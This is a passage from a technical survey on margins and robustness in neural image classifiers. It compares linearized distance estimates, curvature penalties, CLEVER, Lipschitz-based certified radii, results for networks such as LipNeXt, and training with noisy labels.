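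The network has a single output, which serves as the gap. Training may use cross-entropy, or the squared difference between the output and a target of +1 or −1. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best output under each loss is as follows:

| Training loss | Best output | Steepness | Linearized distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | αs | α everywhere | s |
| Squared error | tanh(αs/2) | greatest at the boundary | sinh(αs)/α |

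The outputs under cross-entropy and squared error give the same boundary and predictions, but their linearized distances differ. The estimate is exact under cross-entropy, while under squared error it grows exponentially with the true distance. At α = 10, the squared-error output is tanh(5s), so a point at a true distance of 0.5 has an estimated distance of 7.4.

The theorem does not show that cross-entropy makes the gap linear in image classifiers, whose classes are not Gaussian. The networks Panahi and colleagues trained were also tiny, with two inputs. But the result shows that the estimate cannot be judged from the boundary or the test accuracy alone, since two networks can have the same boundary and accuracy while their gaps approach zero in completely different ways.

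A margin loss can itself encourage saturation. Suppose the gap is tanh(kx), the data point is at x = 0.5, and training can change k. The true distance is 0.5 for every k, but the linearized distance is sinh(k)/(2k), which is 0.59 at k = 1 and 7.4 at k = 5. If the estimate is below the target, training on the exact gradient of the loss increases k, which raises the estimate by flattening the gap around the data point without moving the boundary.

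Fixing the denominator weakens this incentive, because flattening the gap then doesn't raise the estimate used in the update. At k = 5, raising k by 0.01 increases the actual estimate by about 0.06. With the denominator held constant, the apparent increase is only 0.001, from the slightly larger gap.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, trained networks for many epochs beyond the point of lowest test loss. Inputs far from the boundary became increasingly likely to have a tiny loss gradient, and many gradients came out as zero. Burfitt et al. attribute this to the network function converging in regions far from the boundary. However, the cross-entropy gradient also vanishes when the logit gap is large and perfectly linear, so the small gradients do not show that the gap had flattened. Measuring the gradient of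 the logit gap at the same inputs would show whether it had.

### Adversarial training and a curvature penalty

Adversarial training seems to make the linear estimate more reliable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network for 20 epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool. They estimated the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at 100 random test images, using differences between gradients. Before fine-tuning, a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large. Afterwards, the curvature was much lower.

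The curvature of the loss can fall without the gap becoming more linear. For a linear gap, the curvature of the cross-entropy is proportional to the squared gradient norm, so scaling down all the logits can lower it when the network classifies correctly but with only moderate confidence. The measurements by Paiton and colleagues avoid this problem because rescaling the logits doesn't change the boundary or its curvature. They also found flatter boundaries after adversarial training, which makes it more likely that the network itself became more linear.

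Still, the boundary is farther away in a robust network, so the linear approximation has to hold over a longer distance, and the slope can change more along the way. In tests by Paiton and colleagues, an l2 perturbation of 0.1 changed the prediction for almost half of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly. For the adversarially trained network, changing a similar share took a perturbation between 0.5 and 1.

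To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the loss, where z is the direction of the gradient's signs, scaled to length 1. The penalty is zero if the gradient does not change over the step. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve strongly along its gradient. The penalty requires two backward passes, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack.

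The step size h determines how far from the input the penalty measures curvature. The paper gives h = 1.5 and pixel values from 0 to 255. If h is on that scale, the step changes each of the 3,072 values by less than 0.03, far below the attack's limit of 8. If h is on a scale from 0 to 1, the step changes each value by about 7/255, which is close to the attack's limit of 8/255 and fits the stated aim of measuring curvature over more than an infinitesimal distance.

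Starting from ordinary networks, they fine-tuned with this penalty for 20 epochs and attacked the results with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| 18-layer, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide 28-layer, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide 28-layer, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

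CURE gave most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on perturbed images. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, robust accuracy rose from 0.9% to 28.4% under ten steps of PGD at 12/255, compared with 33% for adversarial training in another group's paper. Curvature therefore appears to be a cause of vulnerability as well as a symptom. The penalty also lowered the 18-layer network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 14 points.

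The researchers checked for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps to 40 or 100 lowered the wide network's robust accuracy only slightly, to 41.1%. A gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%, as expected without masking. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the figures for CURE are upper limits on its robustness.

The large margin loss is designed to increase the estimated distance but does nothing to keep the estimate accurate. CURE keeps the gradient steady but sets no target for the distance and relies on the ordinary loss to separate the classes. Combining the two would at least penalize a network for raising its estimates by flattening the gap around the training images, provided that the step h was large enough to detect the flattening.

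### Checking the estimate against attacks

The most direct test would be to compute the linearized distance for each image, search for the nearest class change with a strong attack, and compare the two distances. The search gives only an upper bound on the true distance, so an estimate above that bound must be too large, but an estimate below it isn't necessarily too small.

When Mouton, Theunissen and Davel replaced the linear estimate with a version of DeepFool, the correlations with test accuracy changed, so the two measures are not interchangeable. But ranking networks by mean margin does not show whether the linear estimate is too large or too small for individual images, or by how much.

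The attack results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide an indirect test. If the linear approximation held out to the attack's limit, one step of FGSM would do about as well as many steps of PGD. With the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and a limit of 4/255, accuracy was as follows:

| Attack | Before adversarial fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, l-infinity version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
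| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

For the ordinary network, PGD found a class change within 4/255 for almost every image, but a single linear step of that size (FGSM) failed to find one for 38%. The gradient at those images poorly predicted the location of a boundary less than 4/255 away. After fine-tuning, the difference between FGSM and 20 steps of PGD shrank to about 4 percentage points. The linearized distance should therefore be more reliable for robust networks than for ordinary ones. But the loss uses this estimate to make an ordinary network robust, so training starts when the estimate should be less reliable.

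This test checks the direction of the step more than its length. FGSM always moves the full 4/255, so it can succeed even when the linearized distance is far too short, or too long but still within 4/255. It can also fail by crossing the boundary and then crossing back to the original side.

*Neural Expansion* measures how far an input to an MNIST network with two hidden layers can move before the cosine between the linear prediction and the actual output of the last hidden layer falls below 0.95. In the trained network, this distance was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive. Before training, it was 0.2 to 0.4. After training, the approximation therefore held over the shortest distance in the directions that matter most for the nearest boundary.

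How far the approximation holds depends on the units of the reported ranges. The paper multiplies its directions by 56, the greatest possible distance between two inputs when pixels run from −1 to 1. If the ranges are in multiples of 56, then 0.4 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 11 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. If they are plain distances, it corresponds to 0.2. Paiton and colleagues found a class change within a distance of 2 for about 98% of the images that their ordinary MNIST network classified correctly. The approximation therefore holds well past the boundary if the ranges are in multiples of 56, but may fail long before it if they are plain distances. The cosine also doesn't depend on the length of the output, so a layer that saturates without changing direction would still count as linear.

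A rough comparison between papers suggests that the linear estimate is too large for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The mean estimate for the cross-entropy model of Elsayed and colleagues is about 0.27 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, if it is an l2 distance and their pixels ran from 0 to 255. For the ordinary 50-layer network of Paiton and colleagues, searches found a class change within a distance of 0.25 for about 98% of correctly classified images. This is weak evidence about the size of the error, because the two networks differ in design and a few very large estimates can raise a mean. However, an overestimate is expected when the gap between class scores is flatter at the data points than near the boundary.

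## Proved radii and estimated radii

An attack that finds a class change near x proves that the boundary is near, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the boundary is far away. Proving that requires showing that every input within some distance of x receives the same class. A distance for which this has been proved is called a certified radius.

### The order of the distances

For every image and every norm,

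certified radius ≤ true distance ≤ size of any perturbation that changes the class.

For the gap 1 − x² at x = 0.5, the true distance is 0.5. A search that moves outward in steps of 0.2 first finds a class change at 0.6, and a theorem explained below certifies a radius of 0.41. The linearized distance can be larger or smaller than the true distance. Here it is 0.75, which is larger than even the search result. For x² − 1 at x = 2, it is also 0.75, but the true distance is 1.

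Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The share on which the network is truly robust lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack (*LiST*, 2026). Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions because a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a confidently wrong prediction can also be certified.

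### The largest gradient in a ball

Hein and Andriushchenko proved a robustness guarantee by replacing the gradient at x with the largest gradient in a ball around x. Suppose a change δ closes the gap g to one rival class. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the gap has to fall by g(x). Hölder's inequality limits how fast it can fall at each point of the line, so

g(x) ≤ ‖δ‖_p × (average of ‖∇g‖_q along the line).

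The linearized distance uses the gradient norm at the start of the line instead of this average. Nobody knows the average in advance, because it depends on δ, but it cannot exceed the largest gradient norm in a ball that contains the whole line. If the ball has radius R, no change smaller than

min( g(x) / max_{‖y−x‖_p ≤ R} ‖∇g(y)‖_q , R )

can close the gap. The cap at R is necessary because the gradient may be larger outside the ball. With several rival classes, the smallest fraction counts. Every R gives a valid guarantee, so we can choose the one that gives the largest radius.

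For 1 − x² at x = 0.5, the steepest slope within R of the point is 2(0.5 + R) = 1 + 2R, so the guarantee is the smaller of 0.75/(1 + 2R) and R. A ball of radius 0.2 certifies only 0.2, and a ball of radius 1 certifies 0.25, because it includes much steeper slopes. The best choice makes the two terms equal:

2R² + R = 0.75, so R ≈ 0.41.

This is less than the true distance of 0.5 because the theorem applies the steepest slope in the ball, 1.82, to the whole path to the boundary, while the average slope along that path is 1.5. The second-derivative bound is exact for this function, but neither bound is always better. For tanh(5x) at x = 0.5, the second-derivative bound is 0.31 and the theorem's bound is 0.34.

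| Gap g | Point x | Certified radius | True distance | Linearized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x² | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 − x² | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| tanh(5x) | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| x² − 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.75 |

The radius from this theorem never exceeds the linearized distance, because the ball contains x, so the largest gradient norm in the ball is at least the norm at x. If the certified radius rises above some value, the linearized distance must be above it too, but the reverse doesn't hold. In the earlier example of tanh(kx) at x = 0.5, increasing k from 1 to 5 raises the linearized distance without moving the boundary, while the certified radius falls from 0.46 to 0.34.

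### Local and global constants

The largest gradient norm in the ball is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap. A valid certificate needs this constant or an upper bound on it. Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound for l2 distances and networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem requires a continuously differentiable classifier, so they used softplus units, which resemble ReLUs but have a slope that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

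In such a network, the gradient of the gap is a sum over hidden units, each contributing a fixed vector of weights multiplied by the unit's current slope. If a unit's input weights u have l2 norm ‖u‖, its total input can change by at most R‖u‖ inside the ball, so its slope stays within a known range. With the softplus that Hein and Andriushchenko used, a unit whose total input stays between 0.2 and 0.4 has a slope between 0.88 and 0.98. If the total input stays between −0.6 and −0.4, the slope is below 0.02 and the unit contributes little to the gradient.

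The squared gradient norm is a sum over pairs of hidden units. The bound uses the highest possible slopes where a pair's coefficient is positive and the lowest where it is negative. The result is at least as large as the true maximum, and usually larger, because a single image is unlikely to produce all these slopes at once. With more layers, the calculation must handle almost every path through the network separately, so it soon requires too much computation.

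A global constant is much easier to compute. For one hidden layer, it is at most the norm of the difference between the two classes' output weights, multiplied by the largest singular value of the input weights. But this treats every hidden unit as if it could be fully on, even if it is nearly off everywhere around the image. Hein and Andriushchenko measured how much of the local guarantee remained, on average, when they used the global constant:

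| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

At the smallest value, 0.13, the local constant gives a guarantee about eight times larger than the global one. Since even one hidden layer gave such differences, Hein and Andriushchenko expected global constants to be too coarse for deep networks. This was reasonable for networks trained in the usual way, but later researchers trained deep networks specifically to have small global constants.

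### Penalizing the denominator

Hein and Andriushchenko also proposed a training penalty, the cross-Lipschitz regularizer:

Ω = (1 / nK²) Σ_i Σ_{l,m} ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂²,

where f_l is the logit of class l, n is the number of training images x_i and K is the number of classes. It averages the squared gradient norm of the logit gap over all pairs of classes. They added λΩ to the cross-entropy, which already widens the gaps.

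The cross-Lipschitz regularizer penalizes large gradients, which the large margin loss does not do when it holds the denominator fixed. In the earlier model with features t and 10t − 9, the loss with a fixed denominator treats the two features alike, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty reduces the weight on 10t − 9 ten times as fast as the weight on t. The penalty also discourages larger logits, since multiplying them all by 1.1 raises it by 21%.

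The penalty measures gradients only at the training images, while the theorem requires the largest gradient in a ball. For the gap tanh(kx) at x = 0.5, the slope is 0.79 at k = 1 and 0.13 at k = 5, so the penalty favours k = 5 even though its certified radius is smaller. The penalty encourages a larger radius but does not guarantee one, so proving a radius requires a separate calculation after training.

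The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty improved both the guarantees and the resistance to attack, with a similar or better test error. For one image of the digit 1, the attack needed an l2 change of 1.2 against the network trained with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The first two altered images still looked like a 1, while the third looked between a 1 and an 8. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees were not significantly better than with the other regularizers.

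Hein and Andriushchenko also trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. The penalty made the perturbations found by their attack two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but slightly lowered test accuracy. They had no certificates for these deep networks, so the improvement is only in the upper bound. Their attack took a linearized step and then searched for a nearby boundary point. A stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations, and the penalty could have made the linearized step less useful by flattening the gap. The penalty also made training ten times slower, because it required differentiating the input gradients.

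### CLEVER: estimating the largest gradient by sampling

Since the one-hidden-layer calculation does not extend to large networks, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated the largest gradient norm by sampling. Their score, CLEVER, takes four steps for each image and rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5 around the image, and compute the gradient norm of the gap at each.
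2. Keep the largest of these norms, and repeat for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and take its upper end as the estimate of the largest gradient norm in the ball.
4. Divide the gap by this estimate. If the result exceeds 5, the score is 5.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the largest of many random draws has a limiting distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end, which could lie above every sampled value. Weng and colleagues tested the fit and failed to reject it for almost all images. But the sampled maxima can fit well even if every sample missed a small steep region.

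The geometry of the ball makes such a miss plausible. In 3,072 dimensions, 99.8% of the volume of an l2 ball of radius 5 lies more than 4.99 from the centre, so uniform sampling, which the paper describes, puts almost every point near the surface. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, an optimization attack by Carlini and Wagner changed the class at an average distance of 0.195, where uniform sampling almost never places a point.

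Weng and colleagues compared average scores with the average l2 size of the perturbations found by this attack. In some rows the attack could aim for any wrong class, and in others it had to reach a particular one:

| Network and target class | Attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven layers, any class | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers, any class | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer, any class | 0.253 | 0.219 |
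| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer, runner-up class | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLUs, least likely class | 2.349 | 3.312 |

In the last two rows, the score is larger on average than the perturbation that changed the prediction to the target class, so it cannot have been a lower bound for every image. On ImageNet, the score exceeded the attack's l2 perturbation for 15 to 25% of images with Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and for at most 4% with two other networks. Weng and colleagues regard the score as accurate for most images and note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. Such accuracy may be enough for comparing networks, but a certificate has to hold for every image.

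### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. He also argued that CLEVER shares the main weakness of attacks, because both depend on informative gradients.

His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

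h(x) = ceil(cx) / c,

which rounds each pixel up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, the rounding only reduces the image to 8-bit precision, so the network behaves almost as before. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives its highest possible score. If we put the staircase in front of 1 − x² at x = 0.5, the score is 5, while the boundary is still about 0.5 away.

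CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz-continuous functions, and a staircase with jumps is not one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one as small as we like. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ramps would have to take up less than about a billionth of each step to make even one hit unlikely, because the 512,000 sampled images contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko, in its Lipschitz form, still holds for this function, and the certified radius is tiny because the ramps make the largest gradient in the ball enormous. The failure is only in the sampling, which misses the ramps.

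Goodfellow added that finite precision can cause the same failure without a deliberate staircase. If a sigmoid unit saturates, a computer may round its gradient to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intend the score for designers who know how their network processes an image. Such a designer can use Athalye and colleagues' substitute gradient, which keeps the staircase when computing the logits but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients, reducing each colour to 3 bits and applying JPEG compression.

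| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack, average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations did not inflate the scores, so the reply deals with the staircase when the designer knows it is there and has a good substitute for its gradient. The reply is less convincing on saturation. Weng and colleagues point out that they avoid a saturated softmax by using logits rather than probabilities, but Goodfellow's example was a saturated unit inside the network. They also concede that the score depends on backpropagation working properly. Even with substitute gradients, the score is still a statistical estimate rather than a proof, so the cases in which it exceeded the size of a known perturbation remain a problem.

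The same paper introduces a second-order score, which puts a sampled estimate of the largest second derivative into the second-derivative bound. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the two scores had similar averages. With the runner-up class as the target, the second-order score was larger for 82% of images. The second-order score has the same limitation, because the sample can also miss a sharply curved region.

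Computing a proved upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant avoids the sampling problem. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) does this for a ball around each image and reports a mean certified radius 6.14 times that from a trivial Lipschitz bound.

### Training that keeps a proof

A single constant for the whole network gives a certificate that needs only one forward pass. If a change of size s to the image moves the vector of logits by at most Ls in l2, then

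certified radius = (smallest logit gap) / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 appears because a gap is one logit minus another. This bound is the earlier hidden-layer bound m/L, with the logits as the layer.

Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so methods use upper bounds such as the product of the layers' constants. Overestimating the individual constants makes this product even looser. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that some papers give the sigmoid function a constant of 1, although it is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, that mistake alone would make the bound about a million times larger.

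Four training methods keep a proof while they enlarge the radius. Each divides the logit gap by a different quantity:

| Method | What replaces the gradient norm at x |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin training (Tsuzuku and co-authors, 2018) | √2 times an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the logit vector |
| GloRo networks (Leino and co-authors, 2021) | An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each logit gap |
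| Maximization of linear regions (Croce and co-authors, 2019) | Nothing: the gradient norm stays, but the radius stops at the edge of the linear region |
| Dynamic margin maximization (Fazlyab and co-authors, 2023) | A tighter upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each logit gap |

#### Lipschitz-margin training

To certify a radius ε, every gap has to exceed √2Lε. Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss that enforces this:

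max(0, √2Lε − gap) = √2L · max(0, ε − gap/(√2L)).

The right-hand side is the large margin loss with √2L in place of the gradient norm, ε as the target and an extra weight of √2L. Tsuzuku and co-authors use a smooth version that lowers the true class's score by √2Lε relative to the others before the softmax, so the cross-entropy stays high until the gap is large enough.

Suppose L = 5 and ε = 0.5, so the handicap is 3.54. The cat image with logits 4, 1 and 0 then has an adjusted cat logit of 0.46, which is below the dog logit. The network classifies the image correctly, but its certified radius is 3/7.07 = 0.42, which is less than ε. Multiplying every logit by ten would not help, because L and the handicap would also grow tenfold. Training benefits from this only if it accounts for the change in L. If it treated L as a constant, it would reward larger logits, as the large margin loss does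 when its denominator is fixed.

#### GloRo networks

A GloRo network has an extra output that means "not certified". For each rival class, the network adds εK to the rival's logit, where K bounds how fast the predicted class's lead over that rival can shrink as the input changes. The extra output is the largest of these sums. If the predicted class still has the highest logit, the input's certified radius is at least ε. Otherwise, the network abstains. Training uses an ordinary loss on the enlarged set of outputs, which penalizes both abstaining and misclassifying.

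For the earlier cat image, with K = 10 for both rivals, the extra output at ε = 0.2 is 1 + 2 = 3. This is below the cat logit of 4, so the prediction has a certificate. At ε = 0.4, the extra output is 1 + 4 = 5, which exceeds the cat logit, so the network abstains. The certified radius is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3.

The layers' constants come from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and its transpose to estimate the matrix's largest singular value. The estimate approaches that value from below, so the proof requires enough iterations for the estimate to converge.

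#### Maximization of linear regions

Within the current linear region of a ReLU network, each unit's total input is a linear function of the image, so the distance to the edge where the unit switches on or off has the same form as the linearized distance. Taking the smaller of the distance to the nearest edge and the linearized distance to the decision boundary gives a certified radius. The training penalty of Croce and co-authors has one hinge term for edges that are too close to the image and another for decision boundaries that are too close.

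For the earlier gap g = 2 − t − 3·max(0, t − 0.5), the linearized distance at t = 0 is 2, but the slope changes at t = 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5. The true distance is 0.875. Under this method, a flat gap gives a large certified radius only if the flat region is also large.

#### Dynamic margin maximization

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the method of Fazlyab and co-authors as maximizing a margin while regularizing the Lipschitz constant. The margin is "dynamic" because the gap required for an image depends on the current constant. A tighter bound on the constant also improves the training signal. If the bound is four times too large, the loss requires a gap four times as large as necessary for the radius, and the network may lose accuracy to reach it.

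### Networks with a constant of 1

Many recent methods avoid a large product by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The constant of the whole network is then also at most 1, and the certified radius is at least the smallest gap divided by √2. Most of these methods use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the l2 length of every vector. Brau and colleagues divide the ways of enforcing the limit into three groups:

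- A penalty can push each weight matrix towards orthogonality. This is simple, but the matrix only comes close, so the limit is not strict.
- A formula can turn freely trainable numbers into a suitable matrix, so that every setting of the numbers satisfies the limit.
- An optimizer can start from orthogonal matrices and move only along the set of such matrices.

Training still needs a loss that widens the gaps, because limiting the constant doesn't make the radii large. The certificate is also smaller than the true distance wherever the gap falls more slowly than the limit allows. Brau and colleagues describe a special case in which the two are equal. With two classes, if the gap's gradient has length 1 throughout a region around the boundary, then near the boundary the gap equals the distance, and the linearized distance is also exact.

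*LiST* notes that a rigid limit on a network's Lipschitz constant often prevents the network from producing the large gaps that certification needs. The standard attention layer, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report some of the highest certified accuracies for networks of this kind. Their networks keep orthogonal matrices orthogonal during training and replace convolutions with shifts of the image features, which also preserve length. The radii are measured in the l2 norm, and 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

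| Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million weights | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO, 68 million, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

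Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt model had higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on a small dataset, and they added images from a generative model to the training set. With those images, their largest network's clean accuracy was 5.5 points higher than BRO's, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 was only 1.3 points higher. Increasing model size seems to improve clean accuracy much more than certified accuracy at larger radii.

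Certified accuracy can be far higher than the accuracy an ordinarily trained network keeps under attack. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Paiton and colleagues kept only about 2% of its correct predictions when they searched for adversarial examples within a distance of 0.25. The largest LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 68.6% at a radius of 0.28.

The comparison with adversarial training is less clear. At a radius of about 0.42 (108/255), more than half of the correct predictions of Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network must have survived the search, while LipNeXt is proved robust on 55.8% of all test images. The first figure is an upper limit on robustness, and the second is a lower limit. LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at this radius could be anywhere between 55.8% and its clean accuracy of 92.7%. An attack on the same network would narrow that range.

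These radii are small compared with the perturbations in the usual l-infinity test on CIFAR-10. A shift of 8/255 in every colour value has an l2 size four times the largest radius in the table. An l2 radius of 108/255 covers an equal shift in every value of only about 2/255.

Randomized smoothing is the main alternative for l2 certificates. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote over the network's outputs. It works with any base network, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and each prediction needs many forward passes.

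## Training with wrong labels and with few examples

Larger margins might also improve accuracy on ordinary test images when the training data are poor. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by giving many training images wrong labels and, separately, by removing most of the training set. There is more reason to expect a benefit with few examples than with wrong labels, because the large margin loss also trains the network to place mislabeled images on the wrong side of the boundary and far from it.

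### Accuracy with up to 80% wrong labels

Elsayed and colleagues randomly replaced some training images' labels with wrong ones. They varied the probability of replacing each label from 0 to 80% and kept the wrong labels fixed throughout training.

On MNIST with 80% label noise, the all-layer l2 model classified 96.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy, which is about two fifths fewer errors. The l-infinity model was slightly worse than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the l2 and l-infinity models both beat cross-entropy by 4 to 10 points. All the losses had reached about 90% on CIFAR-10 with clean labels and the full training set, so the advantage appeared only when some labels were wrong.

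### Why a network can learn from mostly wrong labels

At 80% noise, 20% of the images of each digit keep the true label, and each of the nine wrong labels gets about 9%. Of the roughly 5,500 training images of the digit 3, about 1,100 still have the label 3 and about 490 have the label 8. The true label remains the most common one until the noise reaches 90%.

A network that averages over many similar images can therefore find the right answer. If it learned the proportions exactly, it would give the true digit a probability of 0.20 and each of the other digits 0.09. The logit gap would be only 0.8, but the prediction would be correct. A network that memorizes individual labels does much worse. For example, copying the label of the most similar training image would be right only about 20% of the time.

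Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proved in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that, with two classes, randomly flipped labels do no harm if the data are unlimited, the classifier is flexible enough and the loss favours the more likely class, as cross-entropy does. In practice, however, training sets are finite, and deep networks can memorize them even when every label is random.

This test is easier than 80% noise sounds, because the wrong labels are spread evenly and the true label is still the most common one. If every mislabeled cat were labeled "dog", "cat" would stop being the most common label for cats at 50% noise.

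### How memorized labels move the boundary

Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) found in *The Missing Margin* that mislabeled images end up unusually close to the decision boundary. They trained networks with cross-entropy on MNIST with 20% wrong labels and on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, until nearly all the networks had memorized their training labels. They then estimated the l2 input margins of 10,000 training images per network, using an optimizer rather than linearization to find the nearest point at which two logits were equal to within 0.001.

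On both datasets, mislabeled images had much smaller margins on average than correctly labeled images in the same networks. The correctly labeled images also had smaller margins than they did in networks trained on clean labels. Wider networks had larger margins for every type of image, but mislabeled images were still closer to the boundary.

Theunissen and colleagues explain this by the distance between images with different labels. A network that fits the labels of two differently labeled images must put a boundary between them, so their margins cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. Random relabeling gives many nearby images different labels. In one of the largest MNIST networks, the images with the smallest margins tended to be mislabeled images and the correctly labeled images near them. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10.

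A margin loss can discourage a network from memorizing wrong labels. Suppose a mislabeled image lies 5 units inside the region of its true class, with three correctly labeled images each 1 unit away from it and about 5 from the boundary. If the network ignores the wrong label, the signed distances are −5 for the mislabeled image and 5 for each neighbour. If it memorizes the label, the boundary must pass between the mislabeled image and its neighbours, leaving each image about 0.5 from the boundary. The penalty for the mislabeled image falls by 5.5, but the penalty for each neighbour rises by 4.5, so the total rises by 8. Cross-entropy doesn't discourage memorization in this way, because it can approach zero for all four images however close together they are.

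The example assumes exact distances and a target above 5. A loss that uses the linearized distance may miss the penalty if the gap is flat around each image. The experiments also suggest that input margins are not the main explanation. Adversarial training enlarges input margins too, yet Elsayed and colleagues found that it did not help with wrong labels or small training sets. Their models trained with the margin loss only at the input did worse than those trained with it at all layers.

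In a second experiment, Theunissen and colleagues replaced some training images with random noise and kept the labels. On MNIST, the noise images lay at least 10 units from any image with a different label, but still had smaller margins than the real images. The researchers speculate that training put little pressure on the boundary to move farther from the noise images. A margin loss with a high target would add that pressure, but might use some of the network's capacity on images that contain nothing to learn.

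### Losses that cancel random flips

The theory of noise-robust losses suggests another explanation, which depends on how the loss treats all the possible labels of an image. A loss is symmetric if, for any set of logits, the losses for the K possible labels add up to the same constant S. Suppose the loss with the true label is L, and a flip to a random wrong label happens with probability p. The expected loss is then

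(1 − p)·L + p·(S − L)/(K − 1) = (1 − pK/(K − 1))·L + constant.

The noise only shrinks the expected loss and shifts it by a constant, so the same network minimizes it with or without noise. With ten classes, the factor in front of L is 0.11 at 80% noise and stays positive until the noise reaches 90%.

Neither cross-entropy nor the ordinary hinge loss is symmetric, meaning that the losses for the two labels don't always add up to the same constant. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that this can make a linear classifier fail on data it could separate perfectly. With any amount of random label noise in the data they constructed, training with a common type of convex loss does no better than guessing. Van Rooyen and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the hinge loss's floor at zero. Their "unhinged" loss is 1 − v, where v is the score in favour of the given label. The losses for the two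 labels, 1 − v and 1 + v, always add up to 2. Apart from scaling and shifting, it is the only convex two-class loss that is symmetric.

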